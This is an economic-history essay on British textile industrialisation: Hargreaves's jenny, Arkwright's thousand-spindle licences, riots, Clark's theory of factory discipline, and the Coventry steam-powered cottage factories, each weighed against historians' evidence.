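| Jenny, 1770s | 16 | 16 | 26 |
| Water frame, 1770s | 48 | 24 | 51 |
| Jenny, 1790s | 93 | 16 | 74 |
| Water frame, 1790s | 69 | 24 | 92 |
| Hand-driven mule, 1790s | 169 | 40 | 141 |

A sixteen-spindle jenny roughly tripled a spinner's output, from 8 hanks a day at the hand wheel to 25.6. Each spindle produced only 1.6 hanks a day, partly because threads broke more often and the spinner had to stop to mend them.

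### A machine that anyone could copy

Hargreaves lost control of the jenny almost at once. Berg recounts how Robert Peel, the manufacturer who gave Hargreaves work, noticed that Hargreaves's household was sending back more and better yarn. Peel persuaded him to reveal the reason and then insisted on making the invention public. Hundreds of people built their own jennies, and Hargreaves never prospered from the invention.

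The jenny suited the way Blackburn manufacturers gave out work. From about 1750 they had supplied each weaver with a ready-spun linen warp and raw cotton, and left him to get the cotton spun into weft. Spinners were hard to find because worsted manufacturers were competing for them. With a jenny, a weaver's wife and children could spin all the weft he needed. The earliest jennies were easier for children to work than for many adults. Derwent Valley Mills' *History & Development* describes the jenny as too complicated for child labour, which fits the later, larger machines better.

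Families with a jenny earned more. A Lancashire magistrate defending machinery wrote in 1780 that a good spinner could now earn as much as a weaver, or more. Opponents of machinery also accepted that jenny spinners working at home had gained, though estimates of the increase ranged from 20 to 400 per cent. But Berg points out that women in declining farming districts still relied on income from hand spinning, and that the jenny took much of it away.

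### The thousand-spindle licence

The historian Richard Hills argued in 1979 that the water frame could have been a cottage machine too. Berg, who quotes him, adds that the frame Arkwright patented was small and had a handle to turn it. Hills wrote that a replica in the Science Museum in London "spins beautifully", so the design worked at that size. Yet Arkwright's partnership licensed the frame only in units of a thousand spindles. A buyer therefore needed about twenty frames, with about 50 spindles each, and a water wheel to drive them.

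Hills argued that one of the partners must have realised that people would copy a small frame in the privacy of their homes, and the partnership would lose control of the patent. He suspected Arkwright himself, because "it seems in character". This part of his argument is conjecture. The design and the replica show that a small frame was possible, and the licence terms show that the partners did not want to sell one. But in the passage Berg quotes, Hills cites no document in which a partner gives the reason. The Landmark Trust, a charity that restores historic buildings, repeats the thousand-spindle rule in its history of Cromford, the Derbyshire village where Arkwright built his first water-powered mill, but the rule alone does not show why the partners imposed it.

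The patent complicates Hills's account. The key to its drawing, reproduced on the website History of Information, lists only four spindles, but the caption to Getty Images' *Patent specification for Arkwrights spinning machine, 1769* says that a horse mill supplied the power. These descriptions are compatible with Berg's, since a person could turn a small machine by hand even if Arkwright meant horses to drive it in production. He tried horses at Nottingham before moving to Cromford in 1771. He was therefore planning to use power from the start, whatever terms he later offered other manufacturers.

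Arkwright also had more ordinary reasons to prefer large customers. A few dozen mill owners were easier to charge than thousands of cottagers and more likely to be able to pay. His backers, Samuel Need and Jedediah Strutt, had capital to invest, and he hoped to sell large quantities of yarn to the hosiery trade of Derby and Nottingham.

Berg reports Marglin's similar argument that the patent system favoured factories because patents were hard to enforce when people worked at home. Hills's account fits this argument well, but it concerns control of an invention, whereas Marglin's main claim is about control of workers. A thousand-spindle licence did not require fines, fixed hours or an overseer. Its control over the invention was also incomplete, because Arkwright could not stop imitators. People who ignored his patent had good reason to build small frames and hide them at home, yet Berg,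 who finds Hills persuasive, gives no example of anyone who did.

### Could a cottage frame have paid?

A replica can show that a small frame made good yarn, but not that it made enough to be worth buying. Estimates by Maw and colleagues give a rough idea of its output. At 1.6 hanks per spindle per day, a four-spindle frame would have produced 6.4 hanks a day, less than a hand spinner, though the frame's yarn was finer. Sixteen spindles would have produced about 26 hanks, as much as an early jenny. To match a mill's 51 hanks per worker, one person would have needed to turn and tend 32 spindles.

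This assumes a person could keep the spindles turning at mill speed all day. The frame's gearing was heavy, with a separate set of drums and pulleys for every four or six spindles. Around 1800 manufacturers began replacing the frame with the throstle, a lighter version in which a single cylinder drove every spindle. A family using a frame at home might still have found buyers, because the jenny could not make warp yarn, but they would have had to accept low earnings to compete with a mill.

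This supports Landes's view that powered carding and spinning were so cheap that mills would have won anyway. According to Berg, Landes also held that the water frame "was powered from the start and used in factories". His claim that mills would have won anyway can be tested, because Arkwright lost his patent in 1785 and anyone could then build a frame of any size.

### What happened after 1785

Manufacturers built mills. Arkwright had estimated in 1784 that England had about 60,000 water-frame spindles. The merchant Patrick Colquhoun put the British total at 286,000 in 1787, but he was a paid lobbyist for cotton manufacturers and had reason to make the industry look large. According to Maw and colleagues, historians can identify at least 210 mills of Arkwright's type in Lancashire and Yorkshire alone by the mid-1790s. One such mill, for sale at Chipping in Lancashire in 1788, had 20 frames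 with a total of 1,032 spindles. That was almost exactly the old minimum, even though the licences had lost their force three years earlier.

This favours Landes, but the test was imperfect. For sixteen years manufacturers had known the frame only as a mill machine, and Berg argues that by 1785 nobody thought of using it on a smaller scale. The builders at Chipping may have chosen a thousand spindles because that was the cheapest size, or because they were copying an older mill. Small frames would also be hard to find in the records. Maw and colleagues rely on newspaper advertisements for second-hand machinery, which omit most jennies with fewer than 40 spindles because these were too cheap to advertise. Cottage water frames would probably be missing for the same reason.

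Berg has another objection to Landes's idea that the machines were irresistible. On the eve of the French Revolution, England had about 20,000 jennies and 200 mills of Arkwright's type, while France had fewer than 900 jennies and only eight water-frame mills. One reason was that French spinners used a great deal of short-fibred cotton from the eastern Mediterranean, which made coarse, cheap yarn. The jenny needed carefully prepared rovings, and preparing them cost more than such yarn was worth. Spinners around Noyon in Picardy received forty jennies in the 1780s to make yarn for coarse cloth, but only six were still in use in 1789. The machines were much cheaper than hand labour in Lancashire, but they did not have that advantage everywhere.

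### How the jenny left the cottage

The jenny is a better test of whether licences were needed to move spinning out of the home, because its inventor had no such control over it. Manufacturers began gathering jennies in workshops within a few years. Peel may have done so as early as 1768. By 1769 one manufacturer in the Bolton and Bury area had five on his premises, and at about the same time Hargreaves set up several sixteen-spindle jennies in a Nottingham workshop to make yarn for stocking knitters.

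These jennies were no bigger than cottage jennies and used no outside power, which supports Marglin's point that some early factories used the same tools as cottages. But little is known about the hours or rules in these workshops, so they are weaker evidence that the owners wanted discipline.

The machines then outgrew cottages. Makers replaced the jenny's horizontal wheel with a vertical one that was easier for adults to turn, and by the early 1780s some jennies had more than 80 spindles. Even one with 50 or 60 was at least 13 feet wide. The house where Hargreaves is said to have invented the jenny was only about 18 feet by 19. A 105-spindle jenny cost 204 shillings in the early 1790s, roughly six times as much as the overseers had paid for a cottage model.

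Faster spinning also required faster carding. In 1780 the Worsley and Swinton workhouse paid more than £16 for a carding machine to supply its jennies, over nine times what the overseers had paid for one of the jennies. Few families could have afforded a carding machine, but buying one made sense for an owner with a roomful of jennies.

Arkwright estimated that in 1784 weaving families owned 5,333 jennies, one each, and that another 2,667 belonged to people who had several or used them to spin for hire. The jennies in this second group averaged 74 spindles each. If the family machines averaged between 16 and 24, then two thirds of the jennies were still in homes, but they had only 30 to 40 per cent of the spindles. Embezzlement cases against Lancashire weavers show that their families later did much less spinning. In the 1770s and early 1780s, more than 80 per cent of cases in which a weaver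 had received a warp and material for the weft involved raw cotton for the family to spin. By the start of the nineteenth century the figure was below 5 per cent, because employers were supplying weft that others had already spun.

So cotton spinning was moving out of homes even where no patent holder set the size of the business. The engines in Landes's account did not cause all of this movement either, because larger machines had taken spinning out of many homes before steam or water drove them. The hand-driven mule of the 1790s produced finer yarn than the water frame, and more of it per worker. *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning (2024)* uses the records of Samuel Oldknow, a maker of fine cottons, to show that men were taking over the work before mules entered factories, because the larger machines required strength. According to Mokyr, most cotton-spinning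 factories in 1800 were still sheds and workshops with a handful of workers.

### Which machines the crowds broke

Hargreaves's neighbours feared that the jenny would lower piece rates. In 1767, Berg relates, a crowd destroyed his machine, and he moved to Nottingham. In 1769 crowds broke more jennies at Turton, Bolton and Bury.

Much larger riots broke out in 1779, when the American War of Independence had depressed the cotton trade. Crowds attacked ten factories and wrecked the biggest, a mill at Birkacre in which Arkwright was a partner. He also prepared to defend Cromford. A letter from the village described 1,500 small arms, a battery of cannon and more than 500 spears, and claimed that five or six thousand men could assemble within an hour. That year framework knitters also attacked his Nottingham mill after Parliament rejected their bill to regulate wages, so they were probably protesting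 about pay as much as machinery.

The Lancashire rioters broke large hand-driven jennies as well as water-powered machines, but they spared jennies with 24 spindles or fewer. A petition of the period described jennies as "in the Hands of the Poor" and said the patent machines generally belonged to the rich. It also claimed that small jennies did better work than large ones, which owners of small jennies had an interest in saying. The petition's contrast between rich and poor left out the poorest spinners, who had only a wheel, and by 1784 most jenny spindles were no longer in the hands of the poor.

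The riots contradict Landes's statement, which Berg quotes, that nobody raised fears of unemployment against Arkwright. They are weaker evidence against Landes's argument about costs, since the rioters would have had little reason to attack machines whose yarn could not undersell theirs. The rioters' dividing line of 24 spindles suggests that they did not oppose machinery as such. They had accepted the jenny while a family could own one, and turned against it when the machines became too large and expensive for a cottage.

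## What discipline did in weaving mills, knitting shops and potteries

Jennies and mules that had grown too big for cottages had to go into larger buildings, but this did not determine how people would work there. Some early mill owners let spinners keep their own hours, but discipline prevailed across the textile trades, even for workers on piece rates. Workers wanted higher pay to accept it, so Clark asks what owners gained from it.

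It is not obvious what discipline did for output, because the rules punished behaviour only loosely connected with it. Between 1805 and 1813 one cotton mill fined its workers for dancing, for sewing in mill time, for sending out for ale and, in one case, for "Terrifying S. Pearson with her ugly face". Output also differed widely among workers who kept the same hours. In a weaving shed in 1923, thirteen experienced weavers each ran three looms on the same type of cloth. The best got 93 per cent of the looms' potential output and the worst 70 per cent, so the best weaver could have arrived two and a half hours late every day and still matched the worst.

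### Coordination or extra effort

Clark tests two theories. The first is that discipline coordinated people whose jobs depended on one another. If a spinner stayed in bed on Monday, for example, the weavers might run out of yarn. The second, which he calls coercion, is that discipline made people work harder than they would choose to from day to day.

Clark's wage equation, *w = ve − F*, shows why the second theory links discipline to expensive machines. Dividing it by *e*, the worker's weekly effort, gives the most a firm can pay for each unit of work:

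*w/e = v − F/e*

When workers use a costly machine, extra effort lowers *F/e*, the weekly cost of capital divided by effort. The firm can use the saving to offer a higher piece rate, which compensates workers for the rules. With hand tools, *F* is close to zero, so extra effort leaves the firm almost no saving to pass on to workers. Discipline should therefore appear where firms have a lot of fixed capital per worker.

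Coordination should matter most in trades with many stages and valuable goods. A firm that lets workers set their own hours needs a stock of half-finished goods between stages, so that nobody has to wait for an absent colleague. Clark measures the cost of this stock, relative to wages, by *N/b*, where *N* is the number of stages and *b* is wages as a share of the value of output.

### How much more factory hands produced

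Clark compares factory workers in the early nineteenth century with outworkers who used the same techniques. The factory workers earned 1.17 times as much per unit of output and 1.6 times as much per week. Weekly output is the weekly wage divided by the piece rate, so they produced 1.6/1.17, or about 1.37, times as much per week. Clark rounds the difference to a third.

This difference is in output per week, and longer hours could account for all of it. Clark estimates that factory hands would have worked 45 to 53 hours a week instead of 60 to 70 if they had kept the traditional hours of the hand trades, which is also a difference of about a third. The higher piece rate seems to have compensated workers for accepting the rules rather than for leaving home, since workshops that let people come and go paid no more per piece than putting-out merchants did.

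The estimate's weakness is that it treats the cloth a household sold as a measure of how hard its members worked. Thompson, in *Time, work-discipline and industrial capitalism*, quotes the diary of a weaver who also farmed. On a rainy day in 1782 he might weave nine yards. On a January day in 1783 he wove less than three because his cow had calved, and on other days he threshed corn, picked cherries or worked on a mill dam. Outworkers also lost time fetching materials and waiting for them. Clark replies that if costly machines made it worthwhile to concentrate on one trade, independent workers would have done so by choice. That may be right, but some of the extra third still came from people switching from other work rather than working harder.

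Better evidence comes from early twentieth-century experiments by British researchers on people already paid piece rates. Eight workers with fixed hours produced 7.6 per cent more on days when they had to keep silent, and a second study of silence found a rise of 6.7 per cent. When researchers isolated each of ten workers in turn, output rose by 36.4 per cent. The participants disliked both the silence and the isolation. The groups were small, but the experiments compared the same people under different rules, so differences in farming, skill or character cannot explain the results.

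### Arkwright Mills and Freedom Mills

To see how much coordination alone was worth, Clark imagines two weaving mills that compete for the same workers and customers. At Arkwright Mills, everyone works 11 hours a day, six days a week, and latecomers pay a fine or lose their jobs. Freedom Mills requires the same 66 hours' worth of cloth from each weaver, but it opens for 13.2 hours a day, or 79.2 hours a week, and lets people come and go. A weaver there can take a whole day off, or start up to 2.2 hours late every morning, and still finish the week's cloth.

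Freedom Mills has to pay supervisors for longer, burn more coal and hold up to 13.2 hours' worth of extra stock at each stage. Clark estimates that these extra costs would come to about 3 per cent of the wage bill in a typical nineteenth-century weaving mill. Factories were paying about 17 per cent more per piece, so the savings from coordination could not have covered the cost of discipline.

Suppose that Arkwright Mills also gets more cloth from each loom. Clark estimates that the saving in capital costs would let it pay up to 25 per cent more per piece, but a rough check with his other figures gives a smaller number. He puts capital costs in powered weaving at 35 per cent of wages by 1840, or 5.6 shillings a week for a factory hand earning 16 shillings. That is 0.41 shillings a piece if the worker weaves 13.7 pieces, as the factory hand does, and 0.56 if the worker weaves 10, as an outworker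 does. The saving of 0.15 shillings would raise the affordable piece rate by about 15 per cent. This is five times what coordination would save, but slightly less than the premium factories paid. On these figures, discipline roughly paid for itself in weaving by 1840, and it would have paid better in powered spinning, where capital costs were higher.

The fines also fit the coercion theory better. If owners were only recovering the cost of poor coordination, competition for workers should have kept the fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, close to what lateness cost the mill. An overseer at the gate would catch nearly everyone, so the fine itself should have been close to that cost. But a typical fine for arriving five minutes late was two hours' wages. Clark calculates that if a tenth of the workers wanted to arrive up to an hour late, the mill could cover the cost of staying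 open an extra hour by charging each of them nine minutes' pay.

Locking latecomers out made even less sense as a way to coordinate work, because it left a loom idle for hours when the weaver was only minutes late. Some Lancashire weaving sheds kept the looms running by having temporary weavers wait at the mill each morning to replace anyone who was late. In one shed, a permanent weaver who was five minutes late lost the looms for the day.

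### Knitters, potters and miners

Framework knitting used cheap equipment and had few rules. By the 1840s more than 30,000 knitters probably worked in shared shops, which were often open 14 to 17 hours a day. One knitter said "there is no regular superintendence whatever", and the supervisor of a shop with over 50 workers reported that some came in only three or four days a week. Employers wanted more control but thought they had to offer freedom to attract workers.

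One hosier tried to impose regular hours. According to Pollard's *Factory Discipline in the Industrial Revolution*, the men resented being unable to come and go or take holidays when they pleased, and workers from elsewhere mocked them in the evenings. The hosier gave up the experiment. He could not easily have raised pay enough to overcome this resentment because, by Clark's equation, an extra hour's knitting saved him little on the cost of the frame.

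The potteries are a harder test because they combined cheap equipment with an elaborate division of labour. A simple article went through at least 29 steps, from washing the flint to packing the finished ware, and a 1913 survey counted 87 occupations in a group of earthenware factories. If factories needed discipline to coordinate many stages, the potteries should have been among the strictest workplaces in Britain.

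| Trade | Separate stages (*N*) | Wages as a share of output value (*b*) | *N/b* | Fixed capital per worker | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered cotton weaving | 3.5 | 0.112 | 31 | High | Strict |
| Pottery | 20 | 0.5 | 40 | Low | Little |
| Pin making | 14 | 0.5 | 28 | Low | Little |

Clark counts 20 stages for pottery instead of 29 because some people worked in teams. Even so, poor coordination should have hurt a pottery at least as much as a weaving mill. But some potteries in the 1840s stayed open 84 hours a week and probably got no more than 63 hours' work from each person. As late as 1931, a potter said that the trade had no set time for starting or stopping. The pin factories of Warrington were similar, with fewer than half the workers present on Mondays.

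Potteries also had few people to enforce rules. St John (2025), in *The Problem of Worker Effort in British Industry 1850*, reproduces official 1906 figures showing 87 workers per foreman in china and earthenware, compared with 36 in cotton.

Some people in the potteries did work under orders. Skilled men on piece rates employed children to prepare their materials, and Thompson quotes a former potter on how this worked in the 1830s and 1840s. The men drank on Monday and Tuesday, then made up the lost time from Wednesday to Saturday, when the women and children had to work 14 or even 16 hours a day to keep pace with them. Much of the coordination thus took place within small teams whose leaders set the hours. The potteries are strong evidence that a long chain of tasks does not require an employer's discipline, but it was mainly adult men who were free of that discipline.

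Coal mining shows that it matters where the capital is. A mine had costly shafts and steam engines, yet the hewers who cut the coal often took days off when they liked. Capital costs were only 20 to 25 per cent of wages, and much of the capital was in equipment that the whole pit shared. If every hewer had worked a third harder, the pit would have produced no more coal, because the winding gear could not have lifted it. An owner could make up for absent hewers by putting more men at the coal face, whereas an absent weaver left particular looms idle.

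### Houldsworth's spinners

In 1795 the cotton manufacturer Henry Houldsworth managed a hand-spinning factory in Manchester, where mule spinners on piece rates did little on Monday and Tuesday and worked very long hours later in the week. By 1816 he was enforcing a 75-hour week in his powered mills in Scotland. He explained that he had always wanted steady workers, but that steadiness had mattered less when each spinner worked with much less capital.

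Houldsworth's workers changed along with his rules when his machines became more expensive, so the contrast cannot show that discipline made the same spinners work harder. Pollard reports that he found hand spinners so irregular that, when he introduced machine spinning in Glasgow, he wanted "a new set of hands as soon as possible". A comparison within his Scottish mills is more useful. Women who picked the cotton clean by hand could still come and go as they wished, while the machine workers around them kept fixed hours, so Houldsworth evidently did not insist on regular hours for their own sake.

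### How employers taught regular hours

Posting a list of rules was not enough to make people punctual when they had grown up with St Monday. McConnel and Kennedy, a Manchester firm that Pollard considers one of the most enlightened, replaced any spinner who had not arrived within two or three hours of starting time on Monday, assuming he had left. The firm lost about 20 workers a week, or roughly its whole workforce every year.

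Employers relied far more on punishment than on reward. In 1833 a government commission asked mills how they made children obey. Pollard's count of the replies includes 353 mentions of dismissal, 101 of fines or deductions and 55 of beating, though he thinks the last figure is much too low. Rewards of all kinds, including promotion and higher pay, had 34 mentions. The Strutts, who ran cotton mills in Derbyshire, combined reward with punishment by holding back a sixth of wages for three months, then paying it out minus deductions for misconduct. At John Marshall's flax mills the rules bound the overseers as well, and one who talked to a worker during working hours lost his job.

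Pollard regards payment by results as the other great change, because it meant employers no longer believed that people would work only until they had earned enough to live on. By 1833, about 47 per cent of cotton workers in a survey of 225 mills were on piece rates. Many owners, then, used piece rates alongside discipline rather than in place of it.

Thompson finds strict timekeeping long before the cotton mills. Around 1700, the Crowley ironworks had a monitor who recorded to the minute when each day worker came and left, and who deducted time spent in taverns, smoking, singing or arguing. Crowley paid these workers by the day, and an employer who buys hours needs to know that he is getting them, whatever his machines cost. The example therefore doesn't count against Clark, whose puzzle is why piece workers, who lost pay when they were idle, still had to keep to the clock.

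Josiah Wedgwood's pottery shows how much discipline a determined employer could impose without costly machinery. Wedgwood told his clerk to praise and reward punctual workers, and to dock latecomers' pay only after repeated warnings. He also introduced the first recorded system of clocking in. But he could not stop his men leaving for the local holidays, and in 1776 he wrote that "Wakes must be observed though the World was to end with them". Thompson says the potters went back to many of their old habits once Wedgwood was no longer there to enforce his rules. The former potter whom Thompson quotes thought a steam engine that started at six every Monday morning would have cured them of those habits.

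### Indoor work without much control in the shoe trade

The boot and shoe trade at the end of the nineteenth century is a test of whether gathering workers together was enough to give employers control. In the 1850s its merchants had a foreman supervise the cutting of leather, their biggest cost, and sent nearly all the other work out to homes and small workshops. St John argues that this suited them because they did not have to worry about how hard anyone worked. Entry to the trade was easy and scattered home workers could not bargain, so the price of each pair stayed low.

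Machines arrived gradually from 1856, but the first ones, such as the sewing machine, worked well in a home. The strongest push to move work into factories in the 1890s came from the National Union of Boot and Shoe Operatives. It could not organise people scattered across villages, so it threatened to strike against firms that sent work out. Large manufacturers in Leicester agreed readily because they wanted to be rid of small competitors. By the union's account, the share of Leicester's shoe workers outside the factories fell from over half in 1891 to less than 5 per cent in 1892.

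The employers then found that they had little control over how hard people worked in their factories. Each foreman had about 27 workers and often did production work himself. Many firms put the operators of new machines on day wages and tried to supervise them closely, while the union quietly told members to hold back their output, partly to protect jobs. A lockout in 1895 ended on the employers' terms, but complaints about slow work soon returned. British output was about 772 pairs per worker in 1907, compared with 1,512 in the United States in 1905. Better machines and organisation explain some of that gap, and it is impossible to say how much was due to effort.

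An example from the shoe trade does not fit the coercion theory well. In 1904 a Leicester firm began paying workers for each pair they made above a set quantity, and output rose by 22 per cent. The firm used pay to achieve a large part of the third that Clark attributes to discipline. However, the comparison is with day wages rather than outwork, so it shows that the firm's day workers had been holding back, not that piece rates alone would have matched a disciplined mill.

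### Did workers hire their bosses?

If extra effort was worth so much, Freedom Mills could have demanded more cloth each week, or rented out its looms as hosiers rented out knitting frames. Workers who wanted factory earnings could then have had them without factory rules. Cutlery grinders in Sheffield worked under a rental system for at least 40 years, until at least the 1890s, and paid charges for power and space that averaged almost a third of their net wages.

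Clark argues that they could not make themselves do it. Starting five minutes late makes no noticeable difference to Saturday's pay, and neither do the next five minutes, but by the end of the week the delays add up to a wage the worker regrets. He compares this to dieting, where no single mouthful matters. A heavy fine makes the first five minutes expensive, and a locked gate removes the choice. In the published version of his argument, Clark concludes that workers "effectively hired capitalists to make them work harder".

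The hours at Freedom Mills give this some support. A weaver who took Monday off could only just finish 66 hours' work by working 13.2 hours on each of the remaining five days. If she took Tuesday off too, she would have only 52.8 hours left, too few to finish the cloth. The old habit of catching up at the end of the week worked only when enough hours were left.

But Clark himself calls the psychology speculation, and other explanations, such as distrust, fit the same behaviour. Langlois notes that the economist William Lazonick attributed workers' reluctance to trade more effort for more pay to distrust, and St John shows that they often had good reason for it. Employers cut the rate when piece workers earned too much, so workers who held back were being prudent. At the Royal Ordnance factories, a man whose day rate was 21 shillings could expect to earn up to about 28 on piecework before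 a manager reduced the price. Of 218 branches of the engineers' union that answered a survey in 1861, only seven reported no limit on piece earnings. This evidence shows that piece rates could fail for reasons other than weak self-control, but it comes mostly from engineering and from later decades, so it doesn't show that distrust made them fail in the early mills.

The 60 per cent wage premium may have paid for more than discipline. Mills probably attracted people who minded regular hours less or needed money more, and the turnover at McConnel and Kennedy would have sorted them further. Part of the premium may also have paid for skill. Galbi (1994) argues in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor* that early cotton mills employed mostly children because adults who had never worked in a factory were relatively unproductive there. As the industry grew, more adults gained experience, and the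 share of children fell before effective laws required it. This fits Langlois's suggestion that supervision taught people how to work in a mill, but it does not explain why owners kept locking out experienced piece workers.

The premium also reflected the fall in home earnings that Mokyr blames on the mills. A handloom weaver who entered a mill late might earn 60 per cent more than neighbours who stayed at home, yet no more than the family had once earned at its own loom. It would be odd to describe such a weaver as choosing to hire an overseer.

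If workers had wanted employers to hold them to agreed hours, they would at least have needed to know what the hours were. Thompson quotes a Dundee witness who said that mills put their clocks forward in the morning and back at night, and that workers were afraid to carry watches. At another mill the master took away the only watch among the workers because its owner had told the others the time. The later campaigns for a ten-hour day suggest that many people wanted shorter hours on reflection, and not only when they had to get out of bed. They could have wanted both discipline and a shorter day, but Clark's evidence does not show that workers would have chosen the mills' 60 to 70 hours a week if they had thought it over.

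Unusually, organised workers in the shoe trade demanded factories. They wanted the bargaining power that factories would give them, and they then used it to limit how hard they worked. But a trade journal's Leicester correspondent claimed that many home workers would have preferred to stay at home.

Clark's conclusion applies least to children. About 40 to 45 per cent of cotton workers were under 18, and some had started as apprentices bound for years. Clark points out that women and children also worked in undisciplined trades such as pin making and straw plaiting, so their weakness cannot be the reason that discipline arose. That is a fair point about causes, but it does not show that they consented freely. Pollard quotes a cotton master, John Bolling, on three children who had run away from his mill. One boy's mother brought him back and asked Bolling to beat him. Bolling refused but agreed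 to take the boy back, and she beat him herself.

Many children worked for another worker rather than for the mill owner. In the 1830s, according to figures St John takes from Lazonick, 8,136 of the under-18s in the spinning departments of Lancashire, Cheshire and Derbyshire worked for other operatives, and only 1,043 directly for firms. The adult spinner earned a piece rate and paid his young assistants a fixed wage, so when he drove them harder, he kept the extra pay for work they had helped to do.

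## Steam power at home in the Coventry ribbon trade

From the late 1840s, many silk-ribbon weavers in Coventry ran power looms like those in a mill, but in their own attics and without a mill's overseers. One steam engine drove the looms in a whole row of houses.

Ribbons were Coventry's main trade. In the early nineteenth century the city and the villages around it had about 13,000 looms, which supported 30,000 people, according to the Victoria County History's *The City of Coventry* (1969). Merchants gave out silk and paid weavers by the piece from an agreed price list. In the suburb of Hillfields, begun in 1828, most houses had a "top-shop", an upper-floor workroom with large windows and sometimes space for three looms. Many weavers used an engine loom, which despite its name was a hand loom that wove several ribbons at once.

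Steam was slow to arrive. Four steam factories opened in the Coventry area in the 1830s, and all failed. In 1836 the city had only 53 power looms, which belonged to two of its largest manufacturers.

### How one engine drove a row of looms

Most accounts of what happened next rely on J. M. Prest's 1960 history of the trade. Holliss, in *The workhome... a new building type?*, quotes his summary of the weavers' reasoning: why should they travel to the steam engine when it could come to them? Builders put an engine house at the end of a terrace and ran a turning shaft through the attics to drive the looms there. They began with rows of existing top-shops, and the method became common after 1847. People called the result a cottage factory, although no employer supervised the work there.

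Two employers later built cottage factories from scratch. In 1857 the Quaker brothers John and Joseph Cash began a development of 100 houses at Kingfield but completed 48. *Cash's One Hundred Cottage Factory* describes a typical house as having about 55 square metres of living space on two floors and a loom-shop of 25 square metres above. The weavers climbed a ladder to the loom-shop and closed a trapdoor behind them. In 1858 and 1859 Eli Green, a wealthy silk master, built 67 houses in a triangle around a single engine.

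The weavers hired power from the engines' owners for two or three shillings per loom per week, and Green's tenants also paid rent for the house and workshop, according to Historic England's *Working from Home* (2020). Marx wrote in *Capital* that some weavers owned their looms, while others hired them or were buying them on credit. Merchants still supplied the silk and patterns and paid list prices, so this was the putting-out system with rented power.

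These terms gave weavers a reason to keep the looms busy even without an overseer. Suppose a family ran three looms at 2½ shillings each and earned a shilling a piece (an invented price). After paying for power, it would keep 22½ shillings in a week when it wove 30 pieces and 28½ when it wove 36, so it would keep about a quarter more money for weaving a fifth more cloth. But Marx says the rent was due whether or not the looms were working. In a week with orders for only ten pieces, the family would keep 2½ shillings.

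### Whose hours?

A hand weaver could start before dawn, stop for the afternoon and finish at night. Holliss points out that with a power loom she could weave only while the engine was running, so the engine's owner partly decided when she worked. If she took Monday off, she could no longer make up the time by working through Friday night. She could still stop her loom to cook or look after a child, and no one would fine her or lock her out. Little evidence survives of how regularly the weavers worked while the engine was running.

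One family's memories suggest that working at home was not always leisurely. S. L. Sidwell, writing in 1972, described his grandfather's top-shop in Hillfields in about 1899, when gas engines had replaced steam. The family went up at about four in the morning with food for the day, and the looms stopped only for breakdowns. The grandfather checked that everything was running, then left to sell ribbons and came back much later. This is one man's recollection seventy years later, and his grandfather was selling on his own account rather than working for a merchant. But it shows that the head of a household could impose long, regular hours on his relatives even without an employer.

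### Cottages against ribbon factories

By 1859 Coventry had 300 cottage factories with between two and six power looms each, and fifteen large factories with 1,250 power looms between them. The cottage factories therefore had between 600 and 1,800 power looms, about a third to three fifths of the total. This assumes that each cottage factory was a single house, which fits the small number of looms in each, although writers also use the term for a whole block such as Green's.

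The number of cottage factories was still growing when the trade's crisis began. The factory inspector had 383 on his books by late 1860, though some of the increase may reflect better record-keeping. Jones (1987), in *Technology, Transaction Costs, and the Transition to Factory Production*, reports that in April 1860 an inspector named Baker suggested that cottage factories were displacing the larger silk factories. Jones also notes that Baker was enthusiastic about cottage factories.

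Historians, including Holliss and those behind the Victoria County History, have generally judged the cottages less efficient than the factories. But neither source compares the cost of a ribbon or the output of a loom in the two settings. An 1852 article in Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words*, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, reported that Coventry had thirty steam factories, where about 3,000 workers made some 7,000 pieces a week. There is no matching figure for the cottages, so these numbers cannot show which was more efficient. An 1859 count listed only fifteen "large" factories, which suggests that the two counts used different definitions.

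The cottages' weakness in slack times is better documented. Large manufacturers gave out only the work their own looms could not handle, so the cottages lost work first when orders fell. The engine cost much the same to run for a few looms as for a full row. So steam took away outwork's old advantage of low fixed costs for the weavers and engine owners, but the merchants kept it.

Factories may also have paid less for each piece of ribbon. Jones describes one that offered weavers a higher weekly wage than they could normally earn by the piece if they wove far more than the usual length, and gave them assistants to tend the threads. Joseph Fletcher, who investigated the trade for a government commission published in 1840, concluded that this arrangement concealed a piece rate below the list price. The weavers disliked the arrangement despite the higher wage, and the factory had strikes. This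 differs from the pattern Clark found elsewhere, in which factories paid more per piece in return for discipline. It is unclear how much of the extra ribbon came from harder work and how much from the assistants.

The weavers' resistance makes the contest a poor test of which system was cheaper. After long strikes, five of the six leading factory owners agreed to pay list prices instead of weekly wages, and manufacturers stopped building large factories. The Victoria County History therefore calls the planned cottage factories an artificial development that was bound to fail. But the weavers' rules had also held back home production. For years they had barred a weaver's wife and daughters from working any loom except one that wove a single ribbon, so a family had little use for better machines.

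### The treaty, the strike and the collapse

In 1860 Britain signed a trade treaty with France that removed its 15 per cent duty on imported ribbons. Thousands of Coventry weavers were already out of work that year. The 44 largest manufacturers then abandoned the list of prices and refused even a reduced one, and every weaver in the city and within fifteen miles of it went on strike. They gave in early in 1861, but by then little work was left. Coventry's output fell by more than half while imports of French ribbons trebled, and by 1865 fifty manufacturers were bankrupt.

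The whole Coventry ribbon trade shrank, and in 1884 the city had only about a third as many power looms as in 1860. The Victoria County History puts much of the blame on the weavers for defending an outdated system, but if working at home had been the main cause of the decline, the ribbon factories should have prospered as the cottages failed. Silk also struggled in places that had no cottage factories. Jones notes that the weavers of broad silks in Spitalfields, in London, suffered greatly. Wilde (1970), in *Growth, Decline and Locational Change in the English Silk Industry*, attributes the industry's growth in England almost entirely to protective tariffs and considers its contraction after the treaty inevitable.

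A brief revival also suggests that French competition caused the slump. A later account claimed that every loom in Coventry and the district was well employed during the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71. Coventry's French competitors were at war, and its own weavers had not become more efficient. Some manufacturers blamed the slump on a fashion for feathers instead of ribbons, but that would not explain why French imports rose so much.

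The strike's effect is harder to measure. It stopped production just as French ribbons became cheaper, so Coventry may have permanently lost customers. But factory hands joined the strike too, so it affected both factories and cottages and cannot explain why one system would have fared worse than the other. The slump could explain a difference, because cottage weavers were the last to get orders and still had to pay rent on their looms.

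The tariff makes the years before 1860 harder to judge. It protected Coventry's factories and cottages equally from French competition, so it gave the cottages no particular advantage over the factories. But it also kept ribbon prices high, which can keep less efficient producers in business. The cottage factories' growth shows that home weavers could make a living with steam power in a protected market, but not that they could have done so without protection.

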